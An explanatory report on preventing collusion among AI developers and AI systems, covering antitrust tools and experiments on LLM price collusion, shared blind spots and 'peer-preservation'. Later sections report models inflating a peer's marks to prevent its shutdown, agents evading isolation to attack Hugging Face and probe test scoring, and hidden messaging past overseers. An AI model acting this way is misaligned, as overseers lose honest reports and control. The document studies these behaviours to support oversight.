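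The answer depends on the discount factor *d*, which is what a dollar of profit in the next period is worth today. Measured in periods of the whole market's profit, colluding forever is worth

(1 + *d* + *d*² + …) / *n* = 1 / (*n*(1 − *d*))

to each company, and cheating is worth 1. Collusion therefore lasts if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two companies and 0.67 for three. Collusion is harder with more companies because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by taking the rest.

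Now suppose a government pays any company that breaks ranks a reward worth *r* periods of the whole market's profit. Cheating is then worth 1 + *r*, and collusion lasts only if

*d* ≥ 1 − 1/(*n*(1 + *r*)).

For two companies, a reward of one period's profit (*r* = 1) raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. That may not be enough, because if companies discount future profit at 10 percent a year and set prices once a year, *d* is about 0.91 and they would still collude.

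AI systems could set prices every day. The discount rate per period is then only 0.1/365, which makes 1 − *d* about 0.000274. To break up a pair of colluding companies, the reward has to satisfy

1 + *r* = 1 / (2 × 0.000274) ≈ 1,825,

so it must reach about 1,824 days, or five years, of the whole market's profit. In a market that earned $20 billion a year, that would be $100 billion.

Fast price responses favour collusion because a company that cheats keeps the extra profit for only a day before the other company responds. They have less effect on how large the reward for cheating must be. If companies set prices yearly, the reward would still have to equal 4.5 years of market profit, because most of it replaces the future profits that a company gives up by cheating.

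Events that might end the collusion anyway make its future profits less valuable. Ivaldi and his co-authors show that innovation and new competitors reduce the value of those profits in this way, while profit growth increases it. With daily pricing, the reward needed is roughly 1/(*n* × (0.1 + *h* − *g*)) years of current market profit, where *h* is the number of such events expected per year and *g* is the yearly growth in profits.

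| Market | Reward needed, in years of the whole market's profit |
|---|---|
| Two developers | 5 |
| Five developers | 2 |
| Two developers, profits growing 5 percent a year | 10 |
| Two developers, an upset every five years on average | 1.7 |
| Five developers, an upset every five years on average | 0.7 |

If profits grew by more than 10 percent a year indefinitely and nothing ever disrupted the market, no reward would be large enough. In practice, fast growth also attracts new competitors.

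The model assumes that the companies are equal and notice cheating immediately. Differences in cost or quality make collusion harder, because the company with the better product gains more by undercutting and has less to fear from retaliation. So if a court split a developer into equal halves running the same AI system, the halves would find it unusually easy to collude.

### Keeping ownership separate

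Merger control can stop the number of companies from falling, and a ban on crossholdings can stop them from sharing in one another's profits. The best-known evidence on shared ownership comes from airlines. Large fund managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard own shares in several competing airlines. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2014), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, found that fares on a route tended to rise when ownership of the airlines flying it overlapped more. They found the same when they looked only at ownership changes caused by a merger of two fund managers, which was unrelated to fares.

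Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, objected that this measure of overlap also depends on each airline's market share, which fares can affect. They recalculated the measure, replacing one input at a time with made-up values. It still predicted fares when the ownership data were made up, but not when the market shares were.

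Azar and colleagues answered their critics in *A Refutation of “Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects in the Airline Industry”* (2022). When an airline left a route, the critics had set its share to zero without increasing anyone else's. If two airlines had split a route equally and one left, the shares added up to only 50 percent. The test therefore mixed changes in ownership with changes in the number of airlines. After correcting this, Azar and colleagues again found that more shared ownership went with higher fares.

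That correction doesn't address another of the critics' objections. At least one major airline was bankrupt in half of the quarters studied, and the original calculation assumed that a bankrupt airline's shareholders kept full control of it. The link with fares is much weaker without that assumption.

Reviews of the wider research disagree too. *Common Ownership* (Ederer and Tecu, 2025) reports signs of harm in airlines, banking and medicines, but also describes a study of breakfast cereals in which prices fitted ordinary competition better. *A Critical Review of the Common Ownership Literature* (Gerardi, Lowry and Schenone, 2023) finds relatively little evidence of harm in the most convincing recent studies. Tecu co-wrote the airline study, and Gerardi and Schenone co-wrote the critique of it.

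Sceptics doubt that a fund manager with no airline of its own could, or would, get an airline's managers to raise fares. This dispute matters less for AI, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell their own models and can protect their stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI by competing less hard. A ban on stakes in direct competitors would also harm savers less than limits on funds, which Gerardi and colleagues say could make it harder for small investors to spread their risks.

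Selling stakes in rivals wouldn't necessarily make collusion harder. A company that owns part of its rival gains less by undercutting it, which helps collusion last. But the two would also compete less fiercely if the collusion broke down, so they have less to lose by cheating. Ederer and Tecu conclude that the overall effect of these stakes could be to make collusion either easier or harder.

**Shared directors.** Section 8 of the Clayton Act generally forbids competitors to share directors, who could pass on plans or discourage a price war. Yet 16 percent of the companies in a large American share index shared a director with another company in the same industry in 2016, according to a study that Ederer and Tecu cite. In another study, companies' prices and profit margins rose after they began sharing a director with a competitor. An investor may be able to get much of the same influence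 by sending an observer to board meetings instead of a director. Sharma argues that the ban should prevent investors from using observers to steer commercial decisions.

A ban on crossholdings could also miss some holdings if it covered only voting shares. American law exempts purely passive investors from reporting purchases of up to 10 percent of a company's voting shares, but Amazon's 14.6 percent stake in Anthropic carries no votes. The ban would need to cover any right to a competitor's profits, including convertible loans and shares of revenue.

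Courts have little experience with small shareholdings. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their shares in nine coal companies to reduce coal production. Together, the three firms held between 8 and 34 percent of each company. In August 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the case.

### Paying for a second supplier

A large customer can keep a competitor in business by buying from it even when another company offers a better deal. In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney was the only supplier of engines for the US Air Force's F-15 and F-16 fighters. The engines were prone to stalling, and the Air Force thought the company was too slow to fix them. It paid General Electric to develop an alternative, and in 1984 gave General Electric 75 percent of the next year's order and Pratt & Whitney the rest. The two competed for later orders. Robert Drewes,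 an Air Force officer, describes in *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (1987) how Pratt & Whitney offered more durable engines and better warranties once it had a competitor.

The Air Force had to pay for a second development programme and keep spare parts for two engines. Congress later funded a second engine for the F-35 fighter for years, against the Pentagon's wishes, but similar costs led it to stop in 2011 after spending about $3 billion.

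Splitting an order can also make collusion easier. Suppose the winner gets 75 percent of the order, the loser gets 25 percent, and both receive the winner's price. A company that already has half the order gains only another quarter by undercutting. For two companies, the minimum weight they must place on future profits to sustain collusion falls from 0.5 to 0.33.

Large, infrequent contracts make collusion harder. Ivaldi and his co-authors give the example of the US government buying vaccines in bulk, so that each supplier had more to gain by undercutting its rivals and any retaliation came later. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, collusion between two companies would break down if they competed for the whole market less often than about once every seven years. For five companies, the interval is a little over two years. But an AI developer that lost a seven-year contract might not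 survive to bid for the next one, so a government has to choose between keeping a second supplier in business and giving suppliers the strongest reason to compete.

In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts give the department a choice of models, but they are too small to keep a frontier developer in business. Anthropic's was worth less than a thousandth of what the company has promised to spend with Google and Amazon.

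Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to punish one of them. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department, which had other possible suppliers, declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Anyone who wants companies to be a check on the government should therefore want them to have other large customers.

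### Keeping the market open to newcomers

Collusion can't last if newcomers can enter easily, because high prices attract them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives an example from France, where three mobile phone companies had all avoided offering low-cost plans. When a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, the three launched their own low-cost brands to keep their customers.

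Neutrality rules, which would stop model developers from discriminating between similar customers, could help newcomers that build applications on those models. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, a legal assistant that uses OpenAI's models. OpenAI therefore has a reason to treat Harvey better than other legal start-ups. Those start-ups would know if OpenAI cut them off, but they might never find out if it gave them slightly slower answers, so a regulator would have to test the service regularly.

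Neutrality does little to create more frontier models, and might leave more companies dependent on the leading developer's. A neutrality regulator that made developers publish their prices could also help them collude, because each could see at once when another undercut it. The European Commission stopped container shipping companies from voluntarily announcing future price increases in public. A neutrality regulator could instead collect prices confidentially.

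Public computing would help newcomers that can't afford to rent enough chips, but existing projects are small. Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in 2025, has about 5,400 advanced chips, while xAI had 100,000 in one data centre in 2024. A few thousand chips are enough for universities, independent inspectors and small specialised models, but not for a new frontier developer. The European Union has planned public-private centres with about 100,000 chips each. If governments build on that scale, whoever allocates the chips will also decide which newcomers can compete.

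### Rewards for confessing

A leniency programme offers immunity to the first cartel member to confess, so each member must worry that another will confess first. In 2016, for example, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for fixing prices. MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

The United States greatly expanded its own leniency programme in 1993. The economist Nathan Miller studied the results in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009). Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so he looked at how the number of discoveries changed. If leniency exposes existing cartels, discoveries should jump at first. If it also deters new ones, discoveries should later fall below their old level, because there are fewer cartels to find. Miller found both changes, and estimated that the rate at which authorities detected cartels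 rose by about 62 percent and the rate at which companies formed them fell by about 59 percent.

This is fairly good evidence that leniency works against secret agreements, although the later fall could also have happened because cartels got better at hiding. Leniency is much less useful against tacit collusion, which usually breaks no law, so a company that merely matches its competitor's prices has nothing to confess.

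Immunity is also worth far less than the reward needed to separate two developers in the model, which is five years of market profit. It works mainly when companies already expect to be caught. If the two developers expect exposure within two and a half years on average, the reward needed falls to one year of market profit. Leniency therefore depends on investigators who find some cartels without help.

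Rewarding an employee costs much less than rewarding a company. In 2025, the US Justice Department began offering people who report antitrust crimes up to 30 percent of the resulting fines, if these total at least $1 million. An engineer who expected to earn $2 million a year for another 20 years would lose at most $40 million if reporting ended her career, while 15 percent of a $1 billion fine would bring her $150 million. The programme doesn't pay for reports of unsafe models. A California law signed in September 2025 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, but doesn't pay them.

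Employees are likely to become less useful as witnesses. If AI systems take over pricing, research and security testing, fewer people will see enough to report anything. Some of the informers would then have to be AI systems, as Brin proposes.

### Anti-cartel methods for AI systems

Idowu and colleagues sort the methods people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI systems.

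| Method | Version for AI systems | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties | Lower a system's score in training, take away its tools or exclude it from a market | The developer releases a slightly altered copy under a new name |
| Leniency and informers | Let the first system to report keep its earnings, or pay separate systems to watch | Systems make false reports, or take turns colluding and confessing |
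| Monitoring and audits | Record messages, prices and memory, and inspect some cases at random | Systems hide messages in ordinary text or learn what triggers an inspection |
| Market design | Use sealed bids, change trading partners often and mix different models | The restrictions also prevent useful cooperation |
| Governance | Keep inspectors independent of developers and replace them regularly | Systems make too many decisions for people to review |

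In one simulation, simple pricing programs on competing platforms learned to keep prices high without communicating. When the researchers penalised any platform that charged more than the market average, collusion fell sharply, and large penalties almost eliminated it. The researchers could see every price and knew that high prices meant collusion, but in a real market a platform might charge more just because its product is better.

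Leniency can work on pricing programs too. Under one proposal, a regulator promises extra income to the first program that cuts its price, but only if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Because retaliation no longer hurts the first program, each has a reason to cut its price before the others do. Prices should then fall without the regulator paying anything. The promise would therefore cost far less than the reward in the repeated-game model, provided the programs set prices as if the promise would be kept.

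An AI system can confess to colluding only if it can recognise that it is doing so, and a program that has learned by trial and error to keep its price high may be unable to. Reports may also be difficult to check, because an AI system might offer only a summary or an estimated probability where a human informer would hand over emails.

Lasting names, like those in Brin's plan, make it possible to punish AI systems, but they can also help those systems collude. Idowu and his co-authors suggest giving systems temporary names instead. A market operator could privately record which system is using each name, so that it could still punish systems whose trading partners never learned their real names. The operator would itself need close supervision, because it could sell that record to a would-be cartel.

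### Letting AI systems own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. Their argument starts from another prisoner's dilemma, which exists even if nobody wants a fight. People may switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from theirs. A system that expects this has a reason to attack first, and people who expect an attack have more reason to switch it off.

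An AI system that can trade with people gains something from peace. Salib and Goldstein think giving AI systems contract and property rights would work better than just promising never to switch them off. People would gain nothing by keeping that promise, so they would be tempted to break it. Trade benefits both sides, and they can start with small deals, which either side can stop if the other cheats.

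Property rights are least reliable against the strongest AI systems. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of seizing property worth 100, and people will delete it if it fails. Attacking is worth an average of 50 to it. If trade brings it 6 a year, that future income is worth 60 at a 10 percent discount rate, so it is better off trading. But if its chance of success rises to 90 percent, attacking is worth 90, which is more than trade would bring.

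Letting AI systems own property could also help keep them rivals, because they could then earn rewards for exposing one another or lose money as a penalty.

Lasting property makes its owners more patient, though, and patient owners are better at colluding. If two systems each expect their developer to replace them in two years on average, a reward of about ten months' market profit is enough to break up their collusion. If they can keep earning indefinitely, the reward has to be five years' profit.

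AI systems could also become too rich. Suppose they began with 1 percent of all wealth, and their wealth grew by 20 percent a year while everyone else's grew by 3 percent. They would own half of everything after about 30 years, without breaking any contracts. A wealth tax or a limit on holdings could slow this down, but people would have to adopt such a measure while they still had the power to enforce it.

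No country gives AI systems such rights, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating them as legal persons. A-corps, which would have human owners and AI managers, would provide some of the same incentives without changing the systems' legal status. But the human owners would have the final claim on the money, so the systems would have less to lose.

### Who would maintain the rules

Keeping developers rivals for decades means enforcing these rules for longer than most officials stay in office. Regulators can come to see things as the industry does, which is known as regulatory capture. The United States created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways. By 1948, railways could legally agree on rates as long as the commission approved. Idowu and his co-authors recommend rotating staff so that nobody supervises the same company for too long. In AI, this would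 move people away from the developer whose systems they had spent years learning, and there are few to replace them.

A new government can also change antitrust policy. After an appeals court overturned the order to break up Microsoft in 2001, the Bush administration stopped seeking a breakup. But the second Trump administration kept the merger guidelines that Biden's officials had issued in 2023.

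A rule depends less on any one government when several parties can enforce it. American states can bring their own antitrust cases, as Texas did over coal, and so can customers and competitors. Large mergers often need approval in several places. In 2023, Adobe dropped its $20 billion purchase of Figma, another American software company, because of objections from British and European regulators. A developer trying to buy its main rival would probably face similar reviews, even if it had captured the regulator in its home country.

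**Foreign developers.** American rules can't stop two Chinese developers from merging, and a company might move its research abroad to avoid the rules. But foreign developers make it harder for American ones to collude, because they can undercut any high price the American companies agree on. If the US government banned foreign models for security reasons, it would remove some of that pressure, so it should then watch domestic prices more closely.

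Rules that depend on a regulator acting can fail when the regulator is captured, short of money or busy, while other rules stay in force until somebody changes them.

| Instrument | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|
| Merger review | The merger can usually go ahead after 30 days |
| Fixed ban on crossholdings | The ban still applies, and states or competitors can sue if the law lets them |
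| Neutrality rule | Unfair treatment continues until a customer proves it |
| Leniency | Companies stop expecting discovery, so fewer confess |
| Second-supplier contract | The contract ends, and the supplier may close |

Automatic rules can also weaken over time. In 1933, the Glass-Steagall Act separated ordinary banks from companies that deal in shares and bonds. From 1987, the Federal Reserve allowed banks' sister companies to earn a small part of their revenue from that business, and by 1996 it had raised the limit to 25 percent. Congress repealed most of the separation in 1999, after 66 years.

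Since 1994, American law has generally stopped a bank from buying one in another state if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of the country's deposits. JPMorgan Chase was already above that limit in 2023, but it could still buy First Republic because the law exempts failing banks. A limit on mergers between AI developers could fail during a crash if it had a similar exemption. To reduce that risk, the law could require the government to offer a failing developer's models, staff contracts and chips to smaller buyers first, with public loans if necessary.

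A ban on crossholdings is the easiest of these rules to make automatic. The law could require a company to sell any stake above 5 percent in a competitor within a year, without waiting for proof of harm, and anyone with access to the ownership records could check that it had. Neutrality and safety rules need more judgement because the technology changes quickly. Congress could require a review of these rules every few years and keep each one in force until it voted for a replacement. Developers that wanted weaker rules would then have to win a public vote in Congress, rather than wait for the existing ones to expire.

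## Whether AI systems that are supposed to compete collude

Laws can keep AI companies separate, but the AI systems those companies run might still cooperate. Economists have mostly tested this with prices. In a simulated market, they can calculate what competing firms and a monopoly would each charge, then let AI systems set the prices and see which result is closer. Tests of whether AI systems would expose one another's misconduct matter more for preventing a takeover, but they are newer and much rarer.

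### Programs that learn prices by trial and error

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by the economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues, describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices for two competing firms. The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each kept a score for every price it could charge in every situation, tried prices at random at first, and gradually settled on the ones that had earned the most. Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

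Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms would have charged about 1.47, the price at which neither could gain by changing its own price alone. A monopoly that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92. Calvano and his colleagues measured collusion by how much of the possible extra profit the firms captured:

collusion score = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

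On a scale where 0 means competition and 1 means monopoly, two programs scored about 0.85 on average in the main example, three programs 0.64, and four programs 0.56. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices climbed back over the next few rounds. This looks like the punishment that deters members of human cartels from undercutting each other.

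Other economists doubt that the programs had learned a strategy. A program that stops experimenting too early may never discover that undercutting is profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites several studies that trace the high prices to too little exploration or to the learning rule itself. In one of them, prices depended on whether a program also learned from prices it hadn't charged. The programs also needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than any real shop could run.

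The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, many of which could buy pricing software from about 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred this from sudden changes in how often and how quickly each station changed its prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins didn't change if only one adopted the software, but rose if both did. The rise was 28 percent in a 2020 draft of the study.

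This contrast is important because better software could raise profits without collusion, for example by predicting demand more accurately. In that case, a single adopter and stations with no competitor nearby should also have gained, but the researchers found no such gain. The study's two main weaknesses are that the researchers had to infer which stations used the software and couldn't see how it chose prices. They therefore couldn't tell whether rival stations had bought the same program.

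### Language models as price-setters

A language model doesn't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 in Calvano's market. Of the five models they tried, only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price when it was the only seller. They ran 42 markets with two GPT-4 sellers for 300 rounds each. Every round, each seller saw its own recent sales and profits and both sellers' prices, and wrote notes for its next turn. Each seller was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or of the competitor being a computer.

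Prices rose well above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment, but a small change in wording made a large difference. One version repeated the instruction to protect profits, and its sellers earned close to monopoly profits. The other included a statement that a lower price usually sells more, and prices averaged 1.69, about halfway between competition and monopoly. Sellers given the first version also had this information, since they answered correctly every time the researchers asked about it.

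Fish and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by replacing some sellers' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and restarting the market from that point. Those sellers then charged substantially more. This is stronger evidence than the notes alone, because a model's written reasons don't always match what produced its answer.

The researchers repeated the first version in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a model released two years after the original experiment. Prices averaged 1.79, and the sellers still captured about 43 percent of the possible extra profit.

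Language models can also divide a market between them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and colleagues had two model-run firms decide how much to make of two products. Each firm could make a different one of the products more cheaply than its competitor, and each largely gave up the other product. Some of this specialisation would have happened without collusion, because a firm with higher costs makes less of a product even under competition, but customers ended up with less choice of seller.

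### Models from different developers

In these experiments, the same model usually ran every firm. People who want rival developers to check one another need to know what happens when the models differ.

*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, compared same-model pairs with mixed pairs in a market like Lin's, using OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers graded each of 90 runs by how severe the collusion was. Same-model pairs averaged 2.98 and mixed pairs averaged 3.22. With only 15 runs per pairing, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that having two developers reduced collusion. Half of all runs reached grade 4 or above.

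Telling the models not to collude did little to prevent collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini colluded more after the warning. Outside monitoring with fines cut the share of severe cases to 5.6 percent.

Lee ran a larger experiment in September 2026 with four sellers and the cheapest current models from four developers. Each combination of models played 20 markets of 200 rounds. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

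| Sellers | Collusion score | Average price | Markets that settled, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
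| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

A low score doesn't always mean competition. The four GPT sellers usually drifted to prices so high that customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. In four of the all-Gemini markets, every seller opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. In their notes, the models described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

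The most collusive combination was Gemini and Claude, which come from different developers, Google and Anthropic. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models mostly stopped reacting to each other. Prices therefore stayed at the level they had reached, which was high when Gemini was in the market.

The market with one seller from each developer came closest to the competitive price, and half of its runs ended near the competitive level. This result gives the most support to the idea that variety prevents collusion, but Lee found that its statistical significance depended on the test used. The result may also be due to one erratic model, GPT, rather than to the mix of four developers. Markets with at least one GPT seller rarely settled, whoever the other sellers were. Without those markets, the mixed ones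 averaged 0.66 and the same-model ones 0.58.

Keeping prices up also benefited the sellers that did it less than their rivals. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged six cents more on average, and DeepSeek captured much more of the extra profit. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only about a fifth of the time. A real company would probably notice and switch models. But if both Gemini sellers switched to DeepSeek, the result would be the all-DeepSeek market, where the score was only 0.24.

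Lee used one set of instructions and kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. More capable versions could behave differently, and the ranking will probably change within months.

### Where competition held

Some differences between sellers did bring prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran markets with DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable model, and varied one difference between sellers at a time. They told "patient" sellers to maximise profit over a long period and "short-term" sellers to consider only the present.

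| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
| Two short-term sellers | about 0% |
| One patient, one short-term | 10% |
| One with less access to market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient seller and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One patient seller and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Two patient sellers, one running a larger model | 21% |
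| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

The result for unequal data fits the usual theory of collusion, because a seller that can't see its competitor's past prices can't tell when to punish it. The Q-learning program couldn't interpret the language model's attempts to signal cooperation, but the larger and smaller models did cooperate, with the larger setting the price and the smaller following. Keppo and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that a gap in ability prevents collusion.

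Keppo's results for patience seem to conflict with Fish's. When Fish and her colleagues told GPT-4 that earlier profit was always better than later profit, prices hardly changed. But that instruction set only a mild preference, and the sellers still had to maximise profit over many periods, whereas Keppo's short-term sellers had no reason to take future profit into account.

The number of competitors needed to break up collusion may depend on the model. Keppo's four DeepSeek sellers charged 11 percent above the competitive price, and Lee's four sellers using a different DeepSeek model charged 13 percent above it. But four Claude sellers in Lee's market charged over 40 percent above it, a difference that a regulator would miss if it only counted sellers.

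AI systems also kept competing in some auctions. Fish and her colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 bidders bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. Bidders told that lower bids leave more profit made an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value. Those told that higher bids win more often offered nearly the full value and made 0.6 percent.

In most of these experiments, the AI systems followed their owners' instructions to make money. The exception was *Institutional AI*, where models told not to collude still colluded severely in 44 percent of runs. Even then, the collusion harmed customers, not the companies the models worked for. By contrast, a system that was asked to look for a competitor's sabotage and kept quiet about it would be harming its owner. The pricing studies are good evidence that AI systems can reach a cooperative outcome without talking, but much weaker evidence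 that they would conspire against the people they work for.

### Rivals that make the same mistakes

Even if two AI systems don't collude, they may fail to check each other because they have the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for their accuracy.

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results would match on 82 percent. If their results actually match on 95 percent, they are 13 points above chance out of a possible 18, which is a similarity of 0.72. Both models are then wrong on 7.5 percent of questions, so one model checking the other's work would catch only a quarter of its mistakes. Goel's measure also accounts for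 which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even among models of equal ability, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved. This is a problem for any plan to have AI systems judge one another, because the best available judges may also be the least independent.

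Kim and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which covered more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked a wrong answer at random would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

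Some of this overlap comes from the questions, because a badly worded question or a tempting wrong answer can mislead people and models alike. The 60 percent figure therefore doesn't measure shared training alone. Multiple-choice tests are also very different from looking for sabotage in a large program, where the same models might have quite different or worse blind spots.

Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how models answer questions with no single right answer. Asked for a metaphor about time, models from many developers mostly wrote that time is a river or a weaver. This finding is less relevant to oversight than Kim's results, because calling time a river isn't a mistake. But it suggests that asking five companies' models for ideas may produce far fewer than five different ideas.

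Developers make their models alike by training on much of the same public text and using many of the same published methods. Some also train on the answers of a competitor's model, so their own model learns the competitor's confident wrong answers as though they were right. Similarly, when a developer uses another company's model to grade its own model's answers, training rewards any wrong answer the grader marks as correct.

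A government could therefore split a developer into two companies, forbid them to exchange research, and still end up with two models that miss the same flaws.

### Whether models cover for one another

Potter and colleagues (2026) ran a test more relevant to using AI systems as inspectors. They asked models either to assess another AI system whose poor results should have led to its shutdown, or to do a task that put the other system at risk. Without being told to protect the other system, some models inflated its marks or took other steps to keep it running, which Potter and colleagues call peer-preservation.

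*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication published on LessWrong, found the same effect in five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models favoured the other system whatever their past relationship, but more so if records showed that it had been a good colleague. This is a reason to worry about proposals for AI systems to deal with one another for years under permanent names, because the systems would have time to build up such goodwill.

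The replication also replaced the AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad assessment. The models protected the human about as much as the AI system, so loyalty among AI systems doesn't seem to be the cause. Reluctance to harm a colleague fits the results better, although the replication didn't test for a cause. Either motive is a fault in an inspector, but training a model to be honest about its colleagues may be easier than removing an allegiance to other AI systems.

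In the Chinese Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected others more than larger ones did. Giving models more time to reason had no consistent effect. It increased the behaviour in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2.

These findings are still rough. The replication had 50 trials for each combination of model, task and relationship, and some of its rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. Another AI model did much of the scoring, and a reader complained that the results were hard to interpret without the full transcripts. The models also gained nothing by being honest, whereas Brin's plan would reward them for exposing misconduct, so the replication didn't test whether a reward would outweigh their reluctance.

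Some refusals could also interfere with oversight. Claude models sometimes declined to do the assessment because they considered the shutdown unethical. The people in charge can see a refusal and ask someone else to do the assessment, but an inflated mark looks like an ordinary report.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known case of AI agents cooperating against instructions happened in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring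 worked, not to steal the answers.

About 500 agents stayed out of the attack, but this doesn't show that any of them reported it. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If any of the 500 did try to raise the alarm, that apparently didn't help OpenAI find the cause sooner.

All the agents came from one developer, and they were taking a test, not competing for customers or being rewarded for catching one another. The case is therefore a serious warning about relying on many copies, or close relatives, of one model to restrain each other. It is much weaker evidence about whether Claude would have joined or reported an attack begun by GPT.

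It also shows how hard it can be to keep AI systems apart. Drexler's design, which gives critics and proposers few ways to contact one another, would have failed here because the agents found a channel that the designers hadn't planned. AI systems can also hide messages in approved channels. Idowu and colleagues cite experiments in which language models exchanged secrets inside ordinary text without an overseer noticing. The pricing experiments blocked all messages, so they may underestimate how well AI systems could coordinate in a market where they can talk.

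### What stronger systems could do differently

No experiment on today's models can settle what superintelligent systems would do. Yudkowsky expects such systems to cooperate because they could verify one another's intentions, for example by reading code. The sellers in these experiments knew only prices, sales and profits. Their failures to collude are weak evidence against his argument, because they may have lacked the ability. Their successes don't support it much either, since holding a price steady is far easier than proving what another mind will do.

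Trends across models point in different directions. More accurate models make more similar mistakes, which makes them worse checks on one another. GPT-5.2 kept prices high, as GPT-4 had two years earlier. But the larger Qwen models generally protected their colleagues less. Nobody has measured all three tendencies in the same models as they became more capable.

### An experiment with rival inspectors

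A more useful test would give AI systems from rival developers a real chance to report one another. Researchers could plant a security flaw in a program and ask Claude to inspect it. They could tell Claude in some trials that a person wrote the program, and in others that it came from another copy of Claude or from a GPT model that will later inspect Claude's own work.

If Claude misses the flaw in every case, it is inspecting poorly but not dishonestly. If it reports the flaw when a person is responsible but not when the GPT model is, it is protecting a rival. Comparing results across the labels would separate collusion from shared blind spots, which a count of missed flaws can't do. Researchers could then test which has the larger effect, rewarding correct reports or having the same two models inspect each other many times.

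The test would need many more trials than the studies of peer-preservation had. Suppose Claude normally misses 10 percent of flaws but misses 15 percent when it has a reason to keep quiet. Researchers would need nearly 700 trials for each label to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. With 50 trials, the margin of error around a 10 percent rate is about 8 percentage points either way, so researchers could easily miss the difference.

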